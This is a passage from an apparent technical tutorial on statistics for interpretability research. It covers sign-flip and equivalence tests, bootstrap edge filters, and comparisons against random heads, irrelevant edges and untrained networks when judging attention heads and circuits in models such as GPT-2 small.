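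The drawback of using templates as units is that ten is a small sample. Even if B's true average is the same on every template, its sample averages differ by chance, and its clustered standard error will typically be near 0.02. But with ten units the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so B's interval becomes about −0.005 to 0.085, which includes zero. The clustered standard error is also imprecise and could easily be 0.015 or 0.025.

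*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had even fewer groups, with three templates in one setting and four in another. Its nested bootstrap resamples templates first and then items within each chosen template. The resulting intervals are unreliable with so few templates. With three, one resample in nine consists of a single template drawn three times. The paper therefore also reports intervals from resampling only the items. Resampling at both levels can also overstate the uncertainty, because the template averages already contain the variation between words. For B, it would give a standard error of about 0.027 instead of 0.02.

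Another option is a mixed-effects model, which treats each template's effect as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the model pools this spread over all groups, while Miller's clustered formula works directly from the data and allows groups to differ. Miller's formula suits C better because C's template effects look nothing like a bell curve, though neither method helps much when only one template responds.

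### A bootstrap filter for edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to decide which edges may enter a circuit. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data and found that some edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Leaving out edges with a mean score of practically zero, the sign varied for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions.

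These percentages probably understate how many edges have an uncertain sign. Suppose an edge's mean score is 1.5 standard errors above zero, so its 95% interval includes zero. Each full-size resample then has about a 7% chance of giving a negative score, so ten resamples have only about a 50% chance of including a negative score.

Their filter draws τ resamples of the full dataset, with τ = 10, and calculates the edge's score on each. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten scores and forms the interval

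μ ± 1.96 × σ / √τ

The filter keeps an edge if this interval lies entirely beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side.

Dividing by √τ is a mistake if the result is meant to be a 95% confidence interval for the edge's true mean score. Each of the ten scores is already an average over a full-size resample, so σ already estimates the standard error. Dividing σ by √τ gives the simulation error, which measures how closely the average of ten resamples matches the average that endless resampling would give. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats its random interventions 12 times and states that the spread across repetitions is a simulation summary, not a bootstrap confidence interval.

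With ten resamples, the printed interval extends 1.96 / √10 = 0.62 standard errors on each side, and about 46% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. The average of ten resamples also differs a little from the sample mean, which lowers the true coverage to about 45%, and estimating σ from only ten values lowers it further, to about 43%. For head B, the formula would give roughly 0.028 to 0.052, whereas the correct interval is 0.001 to 0.079. More resamples reduce the coverage, to about 15% with 100 and under 2% with 10,000.

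If the threshold were zero, more than half of the edges with a true mean of exactly zero would pass. Leaving out the division by √τ would raise the coverage to about 90% with ten resamples. Since these scores are averages over prompts, saving the score for each prompt would allow thousands of resamples without more model runs, and the analyst could then take the confidence interval from their percentiles.

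Nikankin and colleagues judged the filter by two measures from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Both are computed from a curve that plots the share of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces against the circuit's size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CMD therefore penalises circuits that overshoot the full model as well as those that fall short.

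On the validation data, adding only the filter to the standard method improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task. It made CMD worse in four of the six, once raising it from 0.025 to 0.285. This is probably because weak and inconsistent edges add up, so a circuit without them can strongly favour the right answer and still behave differently from the full model. The researchers used the filter in their final method for CPR but not in the one for CMD. They also tried 5 and 15 resamples, and no number was best throughout. This choice changes how strict the filter is, because under their formula the interval extends 0.88 standard errors on each side with 5 resamples and 0.51 with 15.

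In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report strong CMD scores for an entry that combined the filter with two other changes to edge selection. They suggest that removing inconsistent components may regularise the circuit by stopping it from fitting quirks of the sample. However, the entry's results can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the other changes. Two of the task's organisers also worked on the entry.

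Despite the error in the interval, the filter can still improve a circuit, and validation data can show whether it does. The filter keeps edges whose mean score clears the threshold by at least 0.62 standard errors. This rule is more lenient than a 95% standard, so passing it isn't enough to report an edge as statistically significant.

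## Testing one head against zero and against a negligible effect

Head B's 95% interval barely excludes zero, and it assumes sample means follow a bell curve. The sign-flip test calculates a p-value from the saved shifts without this assumption. The test goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935, according to *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025).

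### The sign-flip test

Under the null hypothesis, each shift is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size. A shift of 0.3 logits could equally well have been −0.3. The signs then behave like coin tosses, and the analyst can generate other equally likely samples by tossing the coins again:

1. Compute the head's mean shift over the n pairs and drop its sign. Call the result T.
2. For each pair, toss a fair coin and multiply the shift by +1 or −1.
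3. Take the mean of the flipped shifts and drop its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count how many of the flipped means are at least as large as T. Call this count k.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

(Here B is the number of random flips, not head B.) None of the steps requires rerunning the model. Dropping the signs in steps 1 and 3 makes the test two-sided, so it can detect harmful heads as well as helpful ones.

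With 10,000 flips, the flipped means for head A have a standard deviation of about 0.09 logits. Head A's real mean of 0.80 is more than eight times that, so no flipped mean reaches it and p = 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. For head B, about 480 of the 10,000 flipped means reach 0.04, so p is about 0.048, the same value an ordinary t-test gives. Repeating the procedure with new coin tosses would typically change head B's p-value by about 0.002, enough to move it across 0.05. With 100,000 flips, the typical change is 0.0007.

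The test requires signed shifts. If the analyst has averaged absolute values, as some attribution methods do, reversing signs doesn't change the average, so every head gets a p-value of 1.

The test also assumes that each shift's distribution is symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables* (2024) allows these distributions to be unknown and to differ between observations, so a head's shifts could vary more on some prompts than on others without invalidating the test.

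Skewed shifts are more of a problem. Suppose a head adds 0.36 logits on one pair in ten, at random, and subtracts 0.04 on the rest, so its true mean is zero. A sample of 20 pairs has a 12% chance of containing none of the large shifts. All 20 shifts are then −0.04, almost no pattern of flips gives a mean as far from zero, and the head wrongly appears harmful. The false positive rate is therefore about 12% instead of the nominal 5%. With 100 pairs, it is about 7%. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves, for a general version of the test, that symmetry keeps the false positive rate at or below its nominal level in samples of any size, and that without symmetry the rate approaches that level as the sample grows.

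### Why the p-value is never zero

With 100 pairs there are 2^100 possible sign patterns, including the one in the real data. That pattern reaches T, so a test that tried every pattern could never give a p-value of zero. Trying only some of the patterns can't provide stronger evidence than trying them all.

The tempting formula k/B ignores this. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain what goes wrong. Under the null hypothesis, the real mean is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 means (ignoring ties), so k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. A head with no effect therefore gets k = 0 with probability 1/(B + 1), and k/B would then report a p-value of zero. At a significance level α, the false positive rate of k/B is

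(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At the 5% level, this is 9.5% with 20 flips, 5.9% with 100 and 5.01% with 10,000. Adding 1 to both k and B removes the excess.

The error is small for one head and a reasonable number of flips, but it can be serious in a large set of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them get a p-value of exactly zero, and these pass any threshold, however strict. (For 144 heads, the smallest p-value that B flips can produce also becomes a concern.)

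The corrected formula remains valid with few flips, but the test is weaker. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), which applies the sign-flip test to paired differences between models, states that the guarantee holds for any fixed number of flips. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used the same correction when comparing the damage from deleting one direction in a model's activations with the damage from deleting 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002.

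Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof. The proof treats the shuffled datasets as independent draws from the null distribution, but they are all rearrangements of the same data. In a sign-flip test, for example, every flipped sample keeps the sizes of the original shifts and changes only their signs. Hemerik and Goeman show that the formula still works if the allowed changes form a group, meaning that the set includes leaving the data unchanged, a way to undo each change, and the combination of any two changes.

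The set of all sign patterns meets these conditions, but a set restricted to patterns that reverse exactly half of the signs fails them because it leaves out the pattern that changes no signs. Hemerik and Goeman warn that the corresponding restriction for shuffled group labels produces too many false positives.

### Flipping a sign and swapping the labels

Whether a sign flip is the same as swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" within a pair depends on how the analyst measured the shift. Here L stays fixed as the Mary logit minus the John logit, and g(x) and g(x′) are the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs.

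| Measure | After a sign flip | After swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | −[h(x) − h(x′)] · u | −[h(x) − h(x′)] · u |
| Patching, noising direction | −(noising effect) | −(denoising effect) |
| Gradient estimate | −[h(x) − h(x′)] · g(x′) | −[h(x) − h(x′)] · g(x) |

For direct contributions, the two operations are the same. The null hypothesis then means that the head's output, measured along u, has no systematic relation to which prompt is the clean one. Dividing each run's term by its own normalisation scale doesn't change this. All of this requires u to stay fixed. If the analyst also redefines "correct" to mean the right answer to the newly clean prompt, u reverses too, the two reversals cancel, and the score stays the same.

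For patching, swapping the labels turns a noising experiment into a denoising one. Suppose that noising a name mover with backups removes 0.04 logits, while denoising it restores 0.30. A sign flip changes the shift from 0.04 to −0.04, but swapping the labels changes it to −0.30. The two operations agree only if noising and denoising have equal effects. The gradient estimate has a similar problem because the gradient comes from one of the two runs.

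An analyst can still apply the sign-flip test to patching effects by assuming that the shifts would be symmetric around zero if the head had no average effect. This assumption is needed because the labels aren't interchangeable. A histogram of the shifts can help show whether symmetry is plausible, although a real effect can also make the shifts lopsided. The assumption seems reasonable for B's bell-shaped shifts.

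### Flipping pairs or templates

Flipping the sign of a zero doesn't change the mean, so the test depends only on head C's ten shifts of 0.40. The mean reaches 0.04 in size only if all ten have the same sign, which happens in 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns. The p-value is therefore about 0.002, which looks like much stronger evidence than head B's p-value of 0.048.

But if C's response depends on the template, one coin toss determines all ten signs, and the analyst should flip the signs of whole templates together. Only one of C's template means differs from zero, so every pattern of flips gives an overall mean of 0.04 or −0.04. These are all as far from zero as the observed mean, so p = 1.

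Hemerik and Goeman also describe a p-value that breaks ties at random. Since every pattern ties for head C, its p-value would be a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the head. Without random tie-breaking, if C had the same shift on m of the ten templates and zero on the others, its p-value would be 2/2^m, so C would need at least six responsive templates for a p-value below 0.05. Head B's p-value rises only to about 0.08 when the units are templates.

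With ten templates, the analyst can try all 1,024 patterns instead of drawing them at random. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002. With five templates it is 0.0625, so no head could be significant at the 5% level, however large its effect.

Having few templates also makes the symmetry assumption more important. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that when the number of groups is fixed, flipping whole groups is valid only if the group errors are symmetric around zero, even if each group is large. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) shows that the test can work without symmetry if there are many independent groups, each with a vanishing share of the total variance. Head C is far from meeting this variance condition because one template accounts for all its variation.

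Averages over many pairs are often more symmetric than single shifts. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reviews a theorem showing that the false positive rate is approximately right when the data are only approximately symmetric. This could justify flipping the signs of the template averages for a head like B, but it helps little with C, whose average on the responsive template is always 0.40.

### A baseline that gave 100% false positives

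In *Before the Choice* (November 2026), Sion reported a case in which dependence between paired measurements ruined a test. The study used a probe, a small decoder trained on a model's activations, to look for information about a path the model had not chosen; it did not measure attention heads. Both puzzles in each pair contained the same two candidate states, but the correct answer switched from one state to the other.

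Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe got both puzzles right, and to test the success rate against 0.25. That is the chance of guessing both answers correctly (0.5 × 0.5) only if the two guesses are independent. Before collecting the data, Sion simulated a probe that had no information about the answers but always gave opposite answers to the two puzzles. Because the correct answers are also opposite, this probe gets both right or both wrong, so its success rate is 0.5. It scored significantly better than 0.25 in 100% of the simulations.

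The revised test subtracted 0.5 from the accuracy on single puzzles, averaged the differences within each family of related puzzles and flipped the signs of the family means. It works whether a guessing probe always gives opposite answers within a pair or guesses independently, because its accuracy is symmetric around chance in both cases. With opposite answers, accuracy on each pair is equally likely to be 0.5 above or 0.5 below chance. With independent guesses, it is 0.5 above on a quarter of pairs, 0.5 below on a quarter and at chance on the rest. Over 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, the false positive rates were 2.24% for opposite answers and 2.46% for independent guesses, against a threshold of 2.5%. On the real data, the probe's accuracy in the main condition was 0.521, with a p-value of 0.18.

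An analyst who counts the templates on which all ten of a head's shifts are positive could make the same mistake by assuming that the signs are independent. For a head with no average effect, the chance of ten positive shifts on a given template is 1 in 1,024 if the signs are independent, but 1 in 2 if the sign depends only on the template. Running the whole analysis on simulated heads with no average effect but realistic dependence between pairs would expose the error before it affected any results.

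### The problem with a null of exactly zero

Even a well-calibrated test of a zero mean is limited because almost no head has a mean shift of exactly zero. A head's output usually differs at least slightly between the two prompts, and that difference passes through later layers to the logits. For the mean to be zero, the positive and negative effects on different prompts would have to cancel exactly, and there is usually no reason why they should.

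For any non-zero mean, enough prompts will produce a significant result, because the ratio of the mean to its standard error grows with the square root of n:

ratio = μ(h) × √n / s

Suppose a head has a true mean of 0.005 logits, about 0.1% of the gap, and a standard deviation of 0.20. With 100 pairs, the expected ratio is 0.25, so the result will probably not be significant. With 10,000 pairs, the same head has an expected ratio of 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The table shows the smallest sample mean that would be significant at the 5% level for a head with B's scatter.

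| Prompt pairs | Smallest significant mean shift (logits) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

The last row is plausible, since Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over 100,000 sentences. At that sample size, most of the model's heads might have effects significantly different from zero, and the number that did would depend mainly on how much compute the analyst had.

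A test against zero is still useful because a rejection lets the analyst be fairly confident about whether the head helps or hurts on average. Without a rejection, even the direction is uncertain. But the p-value alone doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### Minimum-effect and equivalence tests

To deal with size, the analyst can choose a smallest effect of interest, δ, and treat any mean shift between −δ and δ as negligible. There are then two null hypotheses to test:

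minimum-effect test: null hypothesis |μ(h)| ≤ δ

equivalence test: null hypothesis |μ(h)| ≥ δ

Rejecting the first hypothesis is evidence that the head's mean shift is larger than negligible, and rejecting the second is evidence that it is negligible. If we can reject neither, it remains unclear whether the shift is negligible.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, and both can also be done with sign flips. The analyst subtracts δ from every shift and tests whether the new mean is below zero, then adds δ to every original shift and tests whether that mean is above zero. The head counts as negligible only if both tests reject, so the analyst reports the larger p-value.

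Let δ be 0.08 logits, or 2% of the gap. Subtracting 0.08 from head B's shifts gives a mean of −0.04, which is two standard errors below zero, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.024. Adding 0.08 gives a mean of 0.12, which is six standard errors above zero. Both tests reject at the 5% level, so we can conclude that B's effect is negligible by this standard.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ is quicker and gives essentially the same result. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. B's 90% interval, from 0.007 to 0.073, lies inside the range, so its effect is negligible as well as significantly non-zero. Both can hold because its mean shift is probably positive and probably less than 2% of the gap.

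| Head | Unit | p-value against zero | 90% interval (logits) | Result for δ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs | 0.0001 | 0.72 to 0.88 | Larger than δ |
| B | Pairs | 0.048 | 0.007 to 0.073 | Negligible |
| B | Templates | about 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.077 | Negligible |
| C | Pairs | 0.002 | 0.020 to 0.060 | Negligible |
| C | Templates | 1 | −0.03 to 0.11 | Undecided |

The intervals use the ordinary standard-error formula, which is crude for C with only ten templates, but the cluster bootstrap is also inconclusive for C. For the ten sampled templates alone, C's mean is negligible, but its shift on the responsive template is five times δ. An equivalence test on the overall mean can't rule out a large effect on one kind of prompt, so an analyst who wants to dismiss a head should also check the template means.

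Adding prompts can make a tiny effect significantly different from zero while strengthening the evidence that it is negligible. For the head with a true mean of 0.005, a sample of 10,000 pairs with a mean of 0.005 would give a 90% interval of about 0.002 to 0.008. The head's mean would then be significantly different from zero, but also much more clearly below 0.08 than with a smaller sample.

The term "equivalence test" can be confusing because researchers have also used it for a test with the opposite null hypothesis. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared the scores of a circuit and its full model on each prompt. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit does better on about half of the prompts:

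|P(circuit scores higher) − 0.5| < 0.1

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the circuit and the model differ, and a circuit passes if the test does not reject it. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed, but the four they had discovered in trained models failed, including the one for indirect object identification.

Under this arrangement, a circuit can pass because there are too few prompts. Suppose a circuit's true probability of scoring higher is 0.7, well outside the tolerance. With 20 prompts, a binomial test at the 5% level would still pass it about nine times in ten. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted the test to retain the null hypothesis but did not study how often it misses a real difference. In the standard equivalence test, by contrast, a small sample makes it harder to show that an effect is negligible.

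Their criterion also counts how often the scores differ in each direction and ignores the size of the difference. If the "circuit" is the whole model with one head corrupted, it scores higher than the intact model whenever that head's shift is negative. Head B's shift is negative on 42% of pairs, which is within the tolerance. Head C's shift is never negative, so C would fail by the widest possible margin, even though corrupting it leaves 90% of the scores unchanged.

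### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

An analyst can justify a value of δ by estimating how much a shift of that size would change the model's answers. A shift of 0.08 logits turns an even choice between two names into 52% against 48%. Suppose the logit difference on clean prompts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Lowering it by 0.08 on every prompt would change the answer from right to wrong on about 0.9% of prompts. An analyst who considers that negligible has a reason to set δ to 0.08. The same δ would affect more answers on a task where the logit difference is often close to zero.

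Choosing δ to limit the total effect of the heads outside the circuit can make it much smaller. A 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out 118 heads. If each of them contributed just under 0.08 logits in the same direction, their sum would be about 9.4 logits, more than twice the gap. To guarantee that their shifts add up to no more than 0.4 logits, a tenth of the gap, δ would have to be about 0.003. Showing that a single head with B's scatter is within that limit would take more than 9,000 pairs, even if its sample mean were exactly zero. This is a very cautious standard, because real shifts have mixed signs and patching effects don't simply add up. Patching all the left-out heads at once and testing their joint effect is more practical.

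The value of δ also has to suit the measure. Backup heads can hide most of a head's contribution, so a δ of 0.08 is more lenient for patching effects than for direct contributions. One can also derive δ from the effects of components with no role in the task, which requires a comparison with random heads or irrelevant edges.

The obvious objection is that any margin, such as 2% of the gap rather than 1%, is arbitrary. With δ = 0.04, B's 90% interval extends to both sides of the limit, so the result is undecided. An analyst who had already seen the interval could declare B negligible by choosing 0.08, or leave the question open by choosing 0.07. Two teams with different margins could also reach different conclusions from the same shifts.

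The objection is a good reason to fix δ before looking at the results and to explain the choice, but a weaker reason to return to testing against zero. Testing against zero amounts to setting δ to zero, which counts even a shift of a millionth of a logit as an effect. For many heads, the exact choice of δ doesn't change the conclusion. Head A exceeds any δ up to about 0.7, and the head with a mean of 0.005 would be negligible for any δ above about 0.008, given 10,000 pairs. For heads nearer the limit, publishing the confidence interval lets readers apply a different margin.

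## Comparison with random heads, irrelevant edges and untrained networks

A test against zero can show that a head's shift is nonzero, but not that it is unusual, because most other heads might have shifts just as large. To judge whether the shift is unusual, the analyst compares it with a reference distribution of scores, measured in the same way, from components with no known role in the task. If k of the R reference scores are at least as large as the head's, the p-value is (k + 1) / (R + 1), as in the sign-flip test.

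The two tests can disagree about the same heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. For one set, they steered the heads' attention to the part of an image that held the right answer, then to a part that held a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer. The difference was 0.148 (95% interval 0.114 to 0.183), clearly above zero. But 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer averaged 0.147, so the selected set's effect was not unusual. Blocking the heads from attending to the image, however, lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.126 for the selected set and by almost nothing for the random sets.

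Adding prompts can make almost any shift significantly different from zero, but it hardly changes a head's rank among the other heads, because it makes every head's score more precise without changing the true scores.

The conclusion depends on which components, networks or prompts the analyst uses as the reference:

| Reference | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random or layer-matched heads | The head's effect is typical of heads in the model or layer | The head matters more than most |
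| Edges added to a circuit at random | The edge matters more than 90% of the added edges | The edge is unnecessary |
| Untrained networks | The score is typical of the same architecture with random weights | The score depends on what the network learned |
| Irrelevant corruption | The head responds no more to the deciding word than to an irrelevant one | The head responds to the deciding information |

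### Random and layer-matched heads

The simplest way to judge a single head's shift is to compare it with those of the other heads in its layer. Suppose two of the other 11 heads in head B's layer have mean shifts of at least 0.04 in absolute size. Then p = 3/12 = 0.25, and B's shift is unremarkable. Even the largest shift in a layer of 12 heads has a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. Using all 143 other heads in GPT-2 small lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.007, but ignores differences between layers.

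Comparing a head with just one other head is risky because the control may be unrepresentative. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing one head from layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B lowered performance on a test task by 53.3 percentage points, against 16.7 for a control head, a ratio of 3.2. But the control's effect was below the average drop of 25.9 points across all 32 heads in the layer. Removing any of three other heads caused a larger drop than removing the studied head, which therefore had a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125. When the researchers retrained the system with five random seeds, the average ratio of the studied head's effect to the control's fell to 1.8.

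Huang tested a set of five heads in GPT-2 small against many random sets, using the copying task mentioned earlier. Each prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. The procedure had five steps:

1. Generate 200 prompts and split them into 100 for discovery and 100 held out, before measuring any head.
2. Set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and record the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer, separately for each half.
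3. Select the five heads with the largest falls on the discovery prompts.
4. Average those five heads' falls on the held-out prompts.
5. Compare this average with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets that have the same number of heads in each layer but exclude the selected ones.

Huang measured log-probability rather than accuracy because the model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and accuracy would have missed most losses of confidence. The random sets needed no extra model runs, since each set's score is an average of effects already measured one head at a time. The scores therefore don't include interactions between heads, such as backups that take over when several heads are missing.

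Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The table gives the average falls in nats, with the middle 90% of the random sets in brackets. "Copying minus arithmetic" subtracts the same heads' effect on simple addition problems.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying, random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
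| Copying, layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Copying minus arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets reached 0.412, so both p-values were 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The random sets could include the selected heads, which account for about half of the 0.029 average. Including them makes the comparison slightly harder to pass. The layer-matched average is higher even without the selected heads, probably because four of the five were in the first two layers, where heads tend to matter more.

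The selected heads were very likely to pass this test, because they were chosen for large effects on one half of the data and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the other half (rank correlation 0.974). A head that matters for all kinds of text would also pass. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that these heads matter more than most on new copying prompts, but does not show whether they have a specific role in copying.

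The arithmetic comparison tests whether the effect of removing the selected heads is specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between tasks, 0.139 nats, had a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. Huang then repeated the experiment once with a larger sample of 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The selected heads again had far larger effects on copying than either control (p = 0.001 for both), but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

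The DistilGPT2 result was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between tasks. But one arithmetic task isn't enough to establish that the heads are specific to copying, since they might also matter for many other tasks. Huang also used only one split of the data, and notes that setting a head to zero creates an activation that never occurred in training. Zeroing random heads has the same problem, but it may be worse for heads with large outputs.

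Matching can rule out some of these alternative explanations. *ObserverBench* (2026) paired each of eight selected heads with a control from the same layer that shared the same keys and values. Each control was also as similar as possible to its selected head in output size and in how selectively it attended to the target. On 256 separate prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the controls. Output size is unlikely to explain this gap, since the outputs were similar in size. The study didn't match heads on their causal effects because that would have removed the difference being tested.

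The number of random sets matters as much as the matching. In the steering experiment by Kadir and Sonntag, single layer-matched sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of similar heads each used a single random set, which could have made the same selected heads look either excellent or useless. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.004 with 250. In the blocking experiment, two selected sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random ones, but each still had a p-value of 0.004, or 0.048 after correction for 12 tests. A rank-based p-value doesn't measure how far ahead a score is, so it helps to report the distance as well.

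An analyst can also use reference heads to set δ, the smallest effect of interest. If 90% of the reference heads have mean shifts below 0.05 logits in absolute size, the analyst could set δ to 0.05. Head B's 90% interval, from 0.007 to 0.073, would then be inconclusive. Sampling error makes some reference shifts look larger than they are, so a δ chosen this way tends to be too high when there are few prompts.

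### Irrelevant edges

The use of random reference distributions to test whole circuits goes back to Shi and colleagues. One of their tests, for minimality, looks for edges that a circuit doesn't need. Ideally they would compare each edge with a collection of unnecessary ones, but finding the unnecessary edges is the purpose of the test. They get round this by adding edges that they assume to be irrelevant:

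1. Remove one edge e from the circuit and measure the effect, δ(e) = average over prompts of |circuit's score − score without e|. (This δ is a measured effect, not the smallest effect of interest.)
2. Return to the original circuit and add a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one new edge.
3. Remove one of the new edges at random and measure the effect in the same way.
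4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times (10,000 for the two circuits in GPT-2 small), and count how often δ(e) is larger than the effect of the added edge.

The null hypothesis is that δ(e) is larger than the effects of more than 90% of added edges. An edge counts as necessary unless the test rejects this hypothesis. The researchers also divide the significance level by the number of edges tested. With 100 tests and 1,000 added edges, the test would flag an edge as unnecessary only if its effect exceeded those of fewer than about 87% of the added edges. A circuit passes if the test flags none of its edges.

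The table shows the results for all six circuits, as well as the results of the equivalence test described earlier and an independence test. The independence test disables the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score is still statistically related to the full model's score. The two scores should be unrelated if the circuit is solely responsible for the model's behavior on the task.

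| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of a given token (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

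The paper's main text says that the Python documentation circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix says that only the induction and hand-built circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges differ significantly from the added ones. A smaller flaw is that the independence test uses the k/B formula that Phipson and Smyth warn against, and reports a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit.

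Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the full model. This supports the finding that these circuits are not minimal.

The weakest part of the test is the assumption that added paths are irrelevant. Published circuits are often incomplete, and a random path can include a backup head or another component that researchers missed. If 15% of the added edges have larger effects than e, then e can exceed at most 85% of them, and with enough draws the test will classify e as unnecessary even if the circuit needs it. The test can also make the opposite error. Shi and colleagues note that the added edges in the documentation model all had effects close to zero, so an edge with a tiny effect could pass as necessary.

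An added edge can also look irrelevant because the rest of its mechanism is missing. If a component needs two inputs, as in the AND gate described earlier, and the random path restores only one, removing that path changes nothing. The reference distribution therefore comes from edges that have little effect when added to this circuit, some of which may still play a part in the task.

Because δ(e) averages absolute values, it also ignores whether an edge helps or hurts. The added edges are scored in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an edge passing the test doesn't show that its effect has a consistent sign. The test also treats each δ as exact, even though another sample of prompts would give different values.

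To judge whole circuits, Shi and colleagues compared each one with 100 random circuits. At their settings, a circuit has to match the full model better than at least 96 of the random circuits to pass. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the full model. Random circuits of that size may still be easy to beat, because one missing edge may be enough to break the behaviour, and a circuit that includes each edge with a probability of 0.9 has only a 12% chance of including all of any 20 given edges.

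They also disabled each circuit and compared the damage with that from disabling a random circuit of the same size. Disabling any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than disabling random circuits drawn only from outside the circuit under test. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, the difference was no longer significant for the documentation circuit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) similarly draws its random control heads only from those without significant effects. This makes the test easier to pass, because the controls leave out the heads most likely to matter.

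*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selects heads on one draw of prompts and, like earlier work, compares them with random sets. It runs this comparison on a different draw of prompts, using random sets of the same size from the same layers. In one test on the language model Qwen, keeping only the circuit lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 0.28 nats. Keeping a random set of about the same size lowered it by 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 from keeping no heads at all. But the results shifted by up to a nat with the choice of replacement activations, so a circuit's advantage over random heads can depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model.

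Other researchers have redefined minimality so that it doesn't require comparing edges with random ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between circuits with at least one essential component, circuits in which every component is essential, and the smallest possible circuit. It tests whether removing an edge pushes the circuit's error past a fixed threshold. This avoids the assumption about irrelevant paths, but the analyst has to justify the threshold.

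### Untrained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned any task, so an analysis that finds a mechanism in one has gone wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) bases a null hypothesis on this idea. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many locations.

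The procedure is to run the full analysis on the trained network, record how well the explanation fits, and then repeat the analysis from the start on networks with randomised weights. The p-value comes from the same formula as before, but k is now the number of random networks whose explanations fit at least as well. Repeating the whole analysis is important because it includes the search for the best explanation. A method flexible enough to find a good circuit in almost any network will also find good circuits in the random networks, and the p-value will be high.

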